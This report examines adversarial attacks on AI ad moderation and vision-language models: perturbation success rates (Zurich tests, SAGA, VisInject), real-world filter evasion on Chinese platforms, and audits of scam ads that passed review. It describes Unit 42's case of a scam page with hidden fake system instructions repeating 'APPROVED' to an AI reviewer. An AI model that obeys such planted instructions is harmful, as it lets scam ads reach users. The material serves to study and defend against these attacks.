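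A long answer may expose the attack. In another shopping test, the researchers altered a photo of worn-out shoes so that it would resemble Nike Air Jordans to a model. Grok recommended the worn-out shoes over a new pair but mentioned their "Air Jordan styling", although they had no brand. An attentive shopper might notice the discrepancy. Short answers contain fewer such clues, and a yes-or-no answer from a moderation system contains almost none. A written explanation, such as the ones Kuaishou's BLM-Guard produces, would give a human reviewer more to check.

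Even at 4/255 or 8/255, the alterations could also leave patterns that people might notice in a high-resolution picture. The researchers also showed some models an original portrait and its altered copy side by side. The models responded that the pictures showed different people, but correctly picked the altered one when asked which had been manipulated. An ad reviewer normally doesn't have the original for comparison.

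Smaller changes also work less often. In a test with portraits of ten public figures, the researchers altered each portrait to make models identify it as each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images. Four models named the intended person in almost none of the images at 4/255, 22% to 54% at 8/255, and 56% to 78% at 16/255. The Apple Watch attack worked at 4/255, so it was probably an unusually easy case.

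More rounds of adjustment didn't always help. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate peaked at 29% after 10,000 rounds and fell to 22% after 15,000. The later rounds may have fitted the picture too closely to the public encoders.

### A thousand photos and seven commercial models

Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*. They paired each of 1,000 photos with a target caption describing an unrelated picture, such as two giraffes in a zoo. They then altered the photos, asked commercial models to describe them, and checked whether the descriptions matched the target captions.

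Their method, SAGA, also raises the similarity between a picture and its target across several public CLIP models (three here), but it changes one region at a time. It starts with the regions that a public VLM relies on most when it writes a caption, then moves to less important ones. The limit on pixel changes was 16/255, twice the usual limit in the Zurich tests.

A separate language model compared each description with the target caption and gave a score from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5.

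| Commercial model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 67% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12% |

Newer models aren't always more robust. GPT-5.6 Luna was much harder to fool than the older GPT-4.1, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was easier to fool than Gemini 3 Pro. Two earlier methods that also change parts of a picture reached only 8% and 9% on GPT-5.6 Luna, and SAGA did better than both on every model in the table.

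The rates depend heavily on how strictly the researchers define success and which language model scores the results. The next table shows results for the same attack under different rules.

| Rule for success | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge, score above 0.3 | 72% | 76% | 62% |
| Original judge, score above 0.5 | 49% | 59% | 41% |
| Original judge, score above 0.8 | 19% | 27% | 16% |
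| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge, score above 0.5 | 36% | 47% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, score above 0.5 | 26% | 39% | 23% |

SAGA still beat the two earlier methods under each of these rules, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than any single percentage. Under the judge's instructions, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means that two descriptions have the same subject but differ in perspective or detail. An advertiser who wants a model to mistake a banned product for something harmless may only need the model to get the subject wrong.

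Saving the altered photos as compressed JPEG files lowered the attack's average success rate across four models only from 48% to 46%, so ordinary compression during an upload may leave much of the effect intact. But the test photos were only 224 by 224 pixels, far smaller than a typical ad creative, and a platform would have to shrink a larger picture before giving it to a model of this kind.

Kwak and colleagues also tested whether the alterations made models worse at answering questions about a picture. On 100 questions, the average accuracy of four models fell from 71% to 44%. In this test, the attack only had to make the answers wrong, which is easier than making a model produce a particular description.

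### Disturbing an answer or choosing it

Universal attacks use one computed pattern that is supposed to work for many different questions. Studies of such attacks often report success rates of 60% to 80%. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that many published rates mix up changing the model's answer with getting the attacker's chosen content into it. Some studies count an attack as successful if the answer changes, even if that content doesn't appear.

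To separate the two, Liu and Lao tried to make four small public VLMs produce seven phrases, including a web address and "buy now with 50 percent discount today". They combined two existing attacks, applied the result to seven pictures with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and asked the models ordinary questions, such as what a picture showed. They then compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each pairing an answer about the original picture with one about the altered copy.

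| Result | Share of answer pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| The answer changed substantially, according to a language model | 46.6% |
| Anything related to the attacker's phrase appeared | 0.756% |
| The phrase itself appeared | 0.030% |

The last row represents two answers. In one, the model described a screenshot of code as a web browser and included the attacker's address. The discount phrase never appeared word for word, though 1.6% of the answers in that group contained something related, such as a mention of promotional material.

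The 66.4% figure averages results from four models. BLIP-2, which accounted for a third of the pairs, always gave the same answer for the altered picture as for the original. The other three models changed their wording in more than 99% of their pairs. Liu and Lao suspect that BLIP-2 loses the pattern when it shrinks and condenses the picture, but they haven't tested this.

The low injection rates apply to this particular attack. Its second stage turns the computed pattern into noise for an ordinary photo, and much of the exact wording seems to be lost in that step. A single attempt on GPT-4o also failed, but the researchers didn't keep the transcript. They used a language model to judge the answers and checked its judgments against Claude's, which they call a "human labeller".

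VisInject's results are compatible with the Zurich results. Making a model write an exact sentence is harder than making it mistake one object for another, as the watch tests tried to do. SAGA's main success rates also count only descriptions that match the target. In the test with 90 portraits, however, commercial models showed a similar gap. They failed to recognise the person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the attackers wanted in only 22% to 54%.

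The relevant figure depends on the attacker's goal. A seller of banned goods mostly needs the model to miss the product, so the higher figures are more relevant, as long as the wrong answer looks harmless. If the model describes the picture as distorted or reports something else that breaks the rules, the ad may still go to a human reviewer. A seller who wants a cheap watch to pass for a luxury watch needs the model to make a specific mistake, so the lower figures are a better guide. VisInject suggests that someone who wants a shopping assistant to recite a slogan would do better to print the slogan on the picture.

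### From a model's interface to an ad platform

These researchers uploaded pictures to models and search services that returned results directly, and none of them submitted an altered ad to an advertising platform. The Zurich researchers reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

The results are most relevant to a platform that uses one of the tested models or a closely related one. Google, for example, uses its Gemini models in ad review, but the version, additional training and instructions may differ from those of the public service. SAGA's success rate ranged from 12% to 67% across commercial models, so a result for one version is a poor estimate for another.

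Ad review also involves different questions. A model can answer "Which watch should I buy?" by comparing how two products look, but the answer to "Does this ad offer a prohibited financial service?" may depend almost entirely on the words. The altered picture has to mislead the model on the point that the policy covers, and it has to work even after the platform has resized or cropped the ad for different placements.

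Attackers have less opportunity to experiment on an ad platform, but the Zurich researchers point out that they could test many altered pictures on a public model or a private social media account and publish only those that work. This could help an advertiser avoid many rejected ads if the ad platform uses a similar model, but otherwise the test results may be a poor guide to what the platform will accept.

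Approval alone wouldn't prove that an alteration had worked, since the Reuters reporter's test ads went live on Meta without any image attack. To measure the effect, researchers would have to submit matching ads with and without the alteration, from similar accounts and preferably with the platform's permission. If the platform approved 10 of 200 plain ads and 30 of 200 altered ones, the attack would have raised the approval rate from 5% to 15%. If it approved 30 of each, the alteration would have made no difference.

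## Manipulated images and hidden instructions found in circulation

By 2018, promoters of pornography were visibly altering pictures to get them past commercial filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues found thousands of these pictures on two large Chinese platforms (*Stealthy Porn*, 2019). The filters predate CLIP and judged only the picture, so their detection rates are of historical interest. But like anyone who disguises an ad today, the promoters had to keep theirs understandable to customers.

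### Four million pictures from Tieba and Weibo

Between March and July 2018, the researchers' software repeatedly visited the 63 busiest forums on Baidu Tieba, China's largest discussion site, to save pictures before moderators deleted them, and collected 3.8 million. On Sina Weibo, a microblogging site, promoters preferred to post in the comments under popular accounts, and the software collected another 229,000 pictures there.

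To search this collection, the researchers built a detector called Malèna. It relies on the fact that a promoter's picture has to tell customers how to get in touch and keep enough of the pornography visible to attract them. Malèna first discards pictures that contain neither writing nor a QR code. It then locates each person and examines that region separately, so that noise elsewhere matters less. Finally, it runs the suspicious pictures through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Clarifai and Yahoo. A picture counted as a find only if at least one of the four missed it.

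The researchers tested Malèna on 500 pictures that they had labelled by hand, half of them disguised promotions. It flagged 233 pictures, of which 212 were promotions, a precision of 91%. It found 212 of the 250 promotions, a recall of 85%. Most misses happened because the software didn't find the writing in the picture. The false alarms included pictures of athletes, comic books, and close-ups of hands and feet.

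The 91% figure depends on the test's even mix of promotions and other pictures. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other pictures, and the same error rate across four million pictures would have produced about 340,000 false alarms. But it reported only 4,353 pictures in total, so its error rate in the full collection must have been far lower. The paper describes more than 4,000 of them as confirmed.

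The finds amount to about one picture in 1,100 on Tieba and one in 240 on Weibo. A smaller search of 80,000 pictures on Twitter found only six. Yuan and colleagues think the difference comes from China's strict ban on explicit content, which gives promoters there more reason to disguise it.

### What the promoters changed

The researchers sorted the alterations into seven kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because promoters often used more than one kind in the same picture, and 816 pictures had at least three.

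| Alteration | Share of the pictures found |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.9% |
| Covering parts of the body, for example with stickers | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours, including black and white | 3.7% |
| An overlaid texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Transparency, usually over another picture | 1.0% |

Yahoo's detector recognised 40% of these pictures, Baidu's 36%, Google's 30% and Clarifai's 29%. More than a third of the pictures, about 1,550, got past all four. These rates understate the detectors' performance because the count excluded disguised pictures that all four recognised. If there were 4,000 of those, Yahoo's true rate would have been about 69%.

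A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers took 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, altered them in five ways at four strengths, and ran them through Google's and Yahoo's detectors. Even weak noise made the pictures much harder to detect, and stronger noise had little further effect. Stronger blurring made them harder to detect. Reddish pictures were easiest to detect and green ones hardest, which suggests both detectors relied partly on skin colour.

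Noise and blurring work because the early stages of an image classifier detect edges. Noise adds false edges, and blurring weakens the real ones. When Yuan and colleagues inspected the first layer of Yahoo's model, they found that the alterations had badly degraded the edge information that the later layers depend on.

### Why the message survives

Customers looking for pornographic apps will accept a grainy picture, but they need a QR code that scans, so promoters had to disguise contact details in ways that still worked for customers. ZBar, a common free scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the pictures, but WeChat could. Customers already had WeChat on their phones because it is China's main messaging app. In more than 200 pictures, promoters replaced sensitive words with slang, emojis or words that sound alike. For instance, they wrote "penguin" for the messaging service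 QQ, whose logo is a penguin.

Heavy noise removes information that many detectors need, so an attacker can use it without knowing how the filter works. Anybody with a photo editor can add it. Google's 2023 benchmark of visible obfuscations drew on similar alterations that its researchers had seen attackers use.

Researchers had already questioned why an attacker would hide the changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) uses the example of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a photo shows a hot dog. People on Twitter had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no special expertise in machine learning, and they didn't care whether the trick was visible.

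Most of the pictures on Tieba and Weibo advertised pornographic videos, comics, websites and apps. Others promoted gambling sites, drugs and virtual goods for video games. The largest campaign used 1,325 pictures and 1,314 accounts, roughly one account per picture, to advertise at least seven sex apps over three months. Of those pictures, 1,238 were variants of a single image, much as scam advertisers submit many versions of one ad. The paper doesn't estimate what the promoters earned.

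By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such pictures. On Weibo, 399 of the 472 accounts were still active. Promoters had taken over some of the accounts from ordinary users, so they did not have to build up credible accounts themselves. They also appear to have copied each other's pictures and replaced the contact details with their own, which would make sense if those pictures had already escaped removal.

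### Product claims that avoid the forbidden words

Sellers of slimming products and health supplements can show the product openly, but Chinese advertising law and platform rules restrict what they may promise, so they hint at the results. A seller might say that your trousers will start slipping down, or that a product will make you "all legs" below the waist, which suggests that you will grow taller.

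*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from such material. The team, which included Alibaba researchers, gathered 25,380 texts and 48,000 images from Chinese shopping platforms. The paper describes hints, misspellings, slang, emojis, pixelated areas and cropped pictures. To keep a few popular designs from dominating, the team removed duplicates, grouped similar items and sampled from each group.

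| Product category | Texts | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Health supplements | 773 | 4,167 |
| Height growth | 553 | 3,424 |
| Body shaping | 202 | 2,134 |
| Men's health | 652 | 1,738 |
| Women's health | 211 | 1,295 |
| Weight loss | 442 | 1,203 |
| Total | 2,833 | 13,961 |

Legal experts helped write rules for each category, and trained annotators labelled each item as acceptable or with the rules it broke. The researchers then compared these labels with the answers of several AI models (for images, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and professional annotators reviewed the items where the labels and answers differed. This review probably caught many human errors. But the annotators could see the models' answers while reviewing, and the benchmark later tested the same three models, so the final labels may favour them slightly.

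The items come from real shops, so they show what sellers do, but not which filter, if any, a listing had to get past.

In the Single-Violation task, a model receives an item and the rules for its category, and must name every rule the item breaks. The All-in-One task combines all six sets of rules into one long prompt and merges overlapping rules, leaving 26 types of violation.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. An answer was fully correct if the model chose exactly the violations that the experts chose, and partially correct if it chose at least one of them. One picture, for example, advertised a weight loss of 15 kilograms in a month. The experts had assigned it two violations and Qwen2.5-VL-72B named only one, so its answer was partially but not fully correct.

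Xu and colleagues tested 26 models. The table shows results for images from some of the VLMs. The All-in-One figures are for the version of the prompt with examples.

| Model | Single-Violation, partially correct | Single-Violation, fully correct | All-in-One, partially correct | All-in-One, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 27.0% | 65.1% | 59.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.8% | 23.4% | 63.1% | 56.1% |
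| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.6% | 26.1% | 63.9% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 22.1% | 70.4% | 51.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 42.5% | 18.9% | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 44.2% | 12.4% | 39.6% | 36.9% |

Scores also varied widely between products. In the Single-Violation task, Gemini's answers were at least partially correct for 87% of the weight-loss images but only 13% of the supplement images, which lowered its overall score because supplements are the largest category. Text was also difficult. In the same task, GPT-4.1 gave fully correct answers for 32% of the texts, the highest share of any model tested.

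### Did clearer rules help?

Merging the rules raised GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers from 27% to 60%, although the prompt became much longer. Xu and colleagues conclude that ambiguous rules had hurt the models' performance more than long prompts or large numbers of categories. Letting the Qwen3 text models reason before answering changed their scores by at most two percentage points, and adding examples to the merged rules made little difference to most models.

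Part of the gain probably comes from easier scoring. The original weight-loss rules had four headings: named products, exaggerated promises, direct claims and veiled claims. A promise to lose 15 kilograms in a month could fall under more than one heading, and a model that missed one did not get full marks. A single heading seems to cover weight-loss claims in the published examples from the All-in-One task, so a model can get full marks without understanding the ad any better. The scores fit this explanation, since GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers rose by 33 points while its share of partially correct answers rose by only about seven. Converting the old answers to the merged headings and rescoring them would show how much the models had improved.

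Clearer rules still help a platform. A seller who receives a notice about the wrong rule doesn't know what to fix, and human reviewers will disagree less about rules that don't overlap.

Neither score measures how many violations a model would let through. If a model reports a veiled claim where the experts saw an exaggerated promise, its answer counts as wrong, but the platform would still stop the listing. The scores also combine missed violations with false alarms. In one published case, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Claude flagged a men's health product because its name hinted at sexual potency, while the experts had found no violation.

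Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. Two published failures concern ads for children's nutrition products. One ad asked whether a child was too short and said just four tins were needed. The height rules printed in the paper exempt claims about children. Claude cited this exemption and answered that there was no violation, but the experts had recorded one.

Other errors clearly came from the models. When a skin product's name implied that it cured ringworm, Qwen2.5-VL-72B identified the link to ringworm but still answered that there was no violation. Models also misread words that sellers had partly covered or set in unusual lettering, and everyday phrases around a forbidden claim often led them to classify the whole item as harmless.

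All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. Developers have also started to train models specifically on sellers' tricks. *Yuvion VL* (2026) presents a public safety model that learned from examples of tiny text, watermarks, altered logos, partly covered content and AI-generated pictures. Its smaller, eight-billion-parameter version beat GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus on several safety tasks. The developers chose their training examples to represent real evasion, and a person could see most of the tricks they list.

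### Hidden messages to an AI ad reviewer

Advertisers can also write instructions for the AI systems that check their ads. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page that contained such instructions. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against these attacks.

The page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code also contained text hidden from visitors. This text was written as new system instructions, stated that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "APPROVED". This is a prompt injection, and it would work only if a language model treated the text as instructions from its operator rather than as part of the page under review.

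Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one such page. Some used text too small or too faint for people to see, and others sat in parts of the code that browsers don't display. Some repeated the instruction in other languages or in encoded form. The page's author had labelled the attempts in the code as numbered layers, and seems to have worked through a list of known tricks without knowing which would reach the reviewer, or whether a language model would review the page at all.

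The manipulation was in the page's text and code, not in the pixels of an ad image. One variant was closer to an image attack because it drew hidden words on a canvas, an area where a web page can create graphics, and software that extracts text from images might pick them up. It still relied on readable words rather than a computed pattern that shifts an embedding.

Unit 42's evidence shows only an attempt to get past AI ad review, though it calls the case the first real-world "bypass." It also writes that it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker, and it doesn't name an advertising platform that had approved the glasses. A page can be online without having passed any ad review.

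The approach may not work well. AdInject tested web agents with an ad that told them to disregard earlier instructions, and neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet clicked on it. Hidden orders to approve an ad are also strong evidence of bad intent, because an honest shop has no use for them. Trying 24 versions also gives a scanner 24 chances to find one. Still, the attempt takes almost no effort, and the page would only have to reach one poorly defended system.

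Getting content past an AI moderator made up 9.5% of the attacker goals in Unit 42's data on prompt injections across the web. The most common goal, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, which Unit 42 rates as low severity. Unit 42 gives these shares without a total, so they don't show how often scammers try to influence ad reviewers.

### Has anyone caught a computed perturbation in a real ad?

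Yuan and colleagues found no computed, near-invisible perturbations among their pictures when they searched for clean-looking ones that had got past all four detectors. To check that Malèna could find such pictures, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, which missed all of them. Malèna detected 196. They concluded that the promoters probably relied on a fixed set of visible alterations.

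Their result gives a rough upper limit on the share of disguised pictures that used computed perturbations. If that share were r, the chance of finding none among n pictures would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. For 4,353 pictures, the limit is about 0.07% if the researchers would have recognised every case, or about 1.4% if they would have recognised only one in twenty. Either way, the technique was rare or absent among those promoters in 2018.

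The search could have overlooked the most likely kind of attack, though. A promoter on Tieba only had to get past Baidu's moderation, not the detectors from Google, Yahoo or Clarifai. A pattern computed against one model often fails on others, so a manipulated picture might have fooled only Baidu's software. The researchers would have excluded such a picture because they required all four detectors to miss it.

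Evidence from outside advertising supports the same conclusion. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics. The gradients in the title are calculations of how each pixel affects a model's output, like those used in NVIDIA's traffic light experiment. In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) reports that the team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

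Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose image-based software detects phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the software gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. They examined 100 evasive pages and published the screenshots. But uncertain cases are a poor source of strong adversarial examples, because a successful attack can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as happened with the two nudity detectors in the Zurich tests.

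More recent reports describe scams that succeed without disguising pixels. In July 2026, *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* (Bell, 2026) linked fake promotions on Meta's Threads to more than 10,000 websites. The posts used pictures of the YouTube star MrBeast and odd phrases but no obvious links, so any one post contained little that a filter could flag. The security company Gen Digital likewise says in *The Scam Ad Machine* that scam ads thrive because they look legitimate.

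None of these investigations found a computed, near-invisible perturbation in a real ad, but they mostly examined other material: pictures in posts and comments on Tieba and Weibo, shop listings in EVADE-Bench, and a web page in Unit 42's investigation. A thorough search would need a large sample of paid ads in the form advertisers uploaded them.

Outsiders would have trouble recognising a case. Suppose a scammer alters an ad for a fake investment so that the platform's model approves it. Viewers see an ordinary ad. If somebody reports it, the platform removes it as fraud, and nobody has a reason to ask why the model approved it. A database built from public reports will then record a scam or nothing. An unaltered ad that the model approved by mistake would look the same to outsiders.

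A researcher who suspected an attack would usually have only the published copy of the image, which the platform may have resized and compressed. Without the original, a faint pattern is hard to tell from compression noise. The researcher also couldn't run the platform's model, and the altered image might have no effect on a public one. The platform has the uploaded file, the model's scores and the advertiser's earlier attempts, so it could investigate much more easily. But it has reasons to keep its findings private, since publishing a successful attack would show other advertisers what works.

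The searches by Yuan and by Apruzzese and their colleagues are now four to eight years old. Commercial filters have changed since then, and the Zurich tests showed that images computed on public models can fool some commercial VLMs. Such an attack would mainly help advertisers who have to show their product, since other scammers can use a harmless-looking picture.

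## Audits of ads that passed review

Outsiders can see many of the approved ads, but not the files and scores behind an approval. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep a public archive of the ads they have shown. Google's archive is the Ads Transparency Center, and Meta's is the Ad Library. An auditor can search these for ads that break the platform's rules.

### What the archives contain

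An archive entry normally shows the ad and names the advertiser. For ads that ran in the EU, it also gives dates and roughly how many times the ad was shown. These details are useful because platforms include little of this information in their own summaries. The television trade body VAB complains that Google hasn't reported how long scam ads were live or how many people saw them, according to MediaPost's *Google Is Not As Safe A Place To Advertise As TV* (2026).

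Bad ads are hard to find in Google's ad archive. The *Google Policy Paper* from ÖIAT, an Austrian technology institute, points out that people can search the archive by advertiser name or web address, but not by keyword or product type. Somebody looking for scams usually knows neither the name nor the address. The archive also gives few details about targeting. For example, an entry shows whether the advertiser used age to choose its audience, but not which ages it chose.

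According to Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*, Meta's system seemed to let advertisers enter fake or nonsense names in the disclosures that EU law requires, but the disclosures for Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate.

Entries can also change later. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes ads on Meta that used AI to turn photos of children into sexual abuse imagery. Within hours of hearing from the group, Meta removed about 150 such ads that were still visible in its library. It also revised the entries of more than a hundred ads it had already taken down, marking them as violations. A count of marked violations made the day before would have missed those ads.

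The largest gap is that an archive holds only ads that ran, so an auditor can estimate what share of them are bad but not how often review misses a bad ad.

### How AdLens searched Google's archive

*Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов* (Antipov, 2026) describes AdLens, a tool that researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands built to look for deceptive software ads in Google's archive. The researchers started with 188,834 ad creatives for programs, phone utilities and computer equipment that had run in at least one country of the European Economic Area. After they removed exact text duplicates, 112,761 ads remained.

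AdLens mainly analyzes the text in an ad, which it extracts from the image and translates. A small model, EmbeddingGemma, turns each ad into an embedding and ranks the ads by similarity to known scams. This step takes little compute and reduces the number of ads the larger models have to process. Two larger models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, then classify the suspicious ads independently, and a third, Gemma 4, decides the cases where their classifications differ. Anyone can download these models, and the Gemma models come from Google itself.

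| What AdLens found | Ads | Showings in Europe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scareware (false alarms about the user's device) | 238 | over 16 million | A warning that 33 kinds of virus have damaged the phone |
| False or unrealistic claims | 3,346 | 89.9 million | An app that locates anyone by phone number |
| Hidden advertiser or purpose | 258 | at least 1.6 million | A picture with little on it except a "Continue" button |

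The three groups total 3,842 ads, about 2% of the original collection. The researchers removed duplicates before classifying the ads, so the better figure is probably 3.4%, the groups' share of the ads that remained.

A few ads account for much of the reach. One ad with a false claim ran for more than two years and was shown 14.5 million times, about 16% of its group's total, according to Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google's transparency tool, even after they're reported*. A Polish ad that told people their phone had caught 178 viruses while they browsed adult sites was shown about 1.1 million times, according to Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026). Spider's Web cautions that these counts don't show how many people clicked the ads or fell victim to them.

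### How far to trust the count

*Klikasz na własne ryzyko. Sztuczna inteligencja ujawnia skalę oszustw w Google Ads* (Tokarz, 2026) reports that human analysts checked selected samples. Such checks matter because several models can make the same mistake. Suppose each of the three models wrongly flags 2% of honest ads. If their errors are independent, at least two models will wrongly flag the same ad for only about 0.12% of honest ads, or roughly 130 ads in a collection of this size. If they all make the same errors, the panel will wrongly flag about 2,250 ads, more than half the number AdLens found. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 are related, so they probably share some errors.

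Some groups also take more judgement to classify than others. A scareware web ad that reports 33 kinds of virus on a phone without scanning it is plainly deceptive. Ads with false or unrealistic claims, which make up 87% of the total, are harder to judge. For example, an app that promises to recover old photos might work for a customer who kept a backup. The count of scareware ads is therefore probably more reliable.

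AdLens also misses some ads. Its text reader can't handle Cyrillic or Arabic script, and the tool does worse on images without text. A scam that resembles none of the known patterns may rank too low to reach the larger models.

These findings do not contradict Google's statement, reported by the Associated Press (2026), that its Gemini models caught over 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them. The archive would look the same whether the 3,842 ads were 1% of about 384,000 attempts or half of about 7,700.

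AdLens shows that these ads were cheap to find. The researchers rented a graphics processor at $1.57 an hour for less than 12 hours, so running the models cost under $19, on top of $96 for a virtual machine, Help Net Security reports. The processor time works out to about $170 per million ads. A platform would have other expenses, above all paying people to review false alarms, but the price of running the models doesn't explain why the ads stayed up.

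### What happened when the researchers reported the ads

The researchers then reported more than 20 suspicious ads, from ten groups with different themes, through Google's ordinary reporting button. They used an EU account because Google tells users the outcome of their reports in the EU but not in the US.

Google judged that most of the ads followed its rules. Some ads that it agreed were violations were still visible a week later. Google said it couldn't review one scareware ad, although the ad was still public and still being shown.

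The clearest failure involved 42 ads that AdLens traced to a single domain, which belonged to a malware campaign called TamperedChef. The campaign used fake PDF programs to install software that steals people's data. When the researchers reported one of the ads, Google removed it, but the other 41 kept running.

An altered picture can't explain those 41 ads, because once Google had removed the first, it could have found the rest by their web address, without any image-text model. Qiao and colleagues at Google have described a system that searches for images similar to known violations. It may have missed the other ads because they looked too different, or because a removal after a user's report doesn't start such a search.

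Blocking whole domains would help only partly. Ritik Roongta, one of the NYU researchers, told Help Net Security that the scammers register their domains with many different companies and change them often. He also said the team had tried repeatedly to reach Google's trust and safety staff to discuss blocking ads in bulk, and had received no reply. According to Tokarz, Google's general position is that a report sends an ad to the moderation team but doesn't automatically block the campaign.

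Chris Greening, a British hobbyist, describes much the same experience in atomic14's *Why is Google still serving dodgy ads?* (2026). He twice reported a YouTube ad that imitated an iPhone's "storage full" message, with "Yes" and "No" buttons that were only part of the picture. Both times, Google replied that the ad broke no rules. When he then showed the ad to Gemini, Gemini's response was that Google should reject it for imitating a system warning.

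This is a single ad, and Greening doesn't report whether Gemini would have accepted honest ads. Still, the deception in his example was easy to see, and nobody had hidden it from the software.

### A gun permit that doesn't exist

A scam ad can also pass review because nothing in its picture is forbidden. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, covers such ads on Facebook and Instagram in *Grandma got her gun* (2026). The ads were for a nonexistent "national concealed carry permit" that would supposedly let Americans carry a hidden gun anywhere in the country.

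ISD's analysts started with advertisers rather than a sample of ads, and identified more than 20 pages that had together spent over $3.1 million on these promotions. At least ten of the pages seemed to form a single network. The pages ran thousands of ads, which reached millions of users and often targeted older people and veterans. ISD thinks all the ads probably broke Meta's rules on scams and deceptive business practices.

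Because the analysts went looking for such pages, the results don't show how common the scam is among gun ads. The spending is informative, though. Advertisers rarely keep paying for ads that lose money, so customers may well have handed over more than $3.1 million. And Meta wouldn't have needed to judge thousands of pictures one at a time, since a person could look through 20 pages in an afternoon. (New pages might have replaced them, of course.)

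Some of the ads used AI-generated pictures and cloned voices to impersonate police officers, celebrities and elected officials. Although adversarial attacks also involve AI and misleading images, these pictures differ because they are meant to deceive people rather than a model. A model that recognises a police officer in such a picture has identified its content correctly.

To reject the ad, the model would need evidence that the officer never said those words or that the permit doesn't exist. One ad told veterans that "new legislation" had made the permit available online. A model can't rule that out from its training data alone, because a law might have passed after training ended. Unless the model looks up the law, the ad can pass review without anyone tampering with the image.

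### The same picture as an ad and as a post

Nudity is a simpler case, because the violation is in the picture. *Pay-to-Play* (2025), by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, identified more than 3,000 pornographic ads that Meta had approved within a year. The ads were shown over 8 million times in the EU. Many promoted dubious sexual enhancement products or hook-up sites, and some contained AI-generated pornography or a fake of the French actor Vincent Cassel.

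AI Forensics also compared how Meta treated explicit images in ads and in ordinary posts. Meta's systems detected and removed explicit material from the ads when it was posted from an ordinary account, even though the identical material had run as advertising.

This comparison is more informative than a count of bad ads because it uses the same picture as a post and as an ad. If Meta can recognise the picture as pornography in a post, a lack of suitable technology doesn't explain why it ran as an ad. AI Forensics concludes that Meta has the technology and chooses not to apply it to paying advertisers.

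The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good, but the test doesn't establish the second half. Meta may use different models for ads and posts, or require more certainty before it blocks a customer. The advertisers' accounts may have had the kind of protection that a Reuters reporter bought from large Chinese agencies, and Meta might treat a new test account more strictly than an established user's. Any of these would produce the same result, even if nobody at Meta had decided to exempt pornographic ads.

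There is no sign that the advertisers used an adversarial attack, and it would be strange to go to that trouble for an ad that another part of the company recognises immediately. The comparison doesn't completely rule one out, though, because a pixel pattern computed against the ad model might not transfer to the model that checks posts.

According to Kowatek's *Meta allowed pornographic ads that break its content moderation rules* (2025), Meta replied that it prohibits nudity in ads as well as posts and was removing the examples it had received. It added that bad actors are "constantly evolving".

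Openly explicit ads have continued to appear. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* describes thousands of sexual or suggestive ads, some of which showed AI-generated women baring their breasts. A second Indicator audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 ads for nudify sites since February 2026. Many came from repeat offenders that Meta could easily have detected. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of the ads and took no action on 1,616. Its reviewers or automated systems could therefore recognise most of the ads, but often did so only after the ads had sent visitors to the sites.

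### Why did a bad ad pass?

An adversarial attack can get a bad ad approved, but so can several other failures. The table lists the main ones, with the evidence that would point to each.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The advertiser altered the picture to fool a model | Review rejects an unaltered copy from a similar account |
| Cloaking | The landing page changes with the visitor's device or location |
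| A policy that is too narrow | Reviewers who see exactly what users see still allow the ad |
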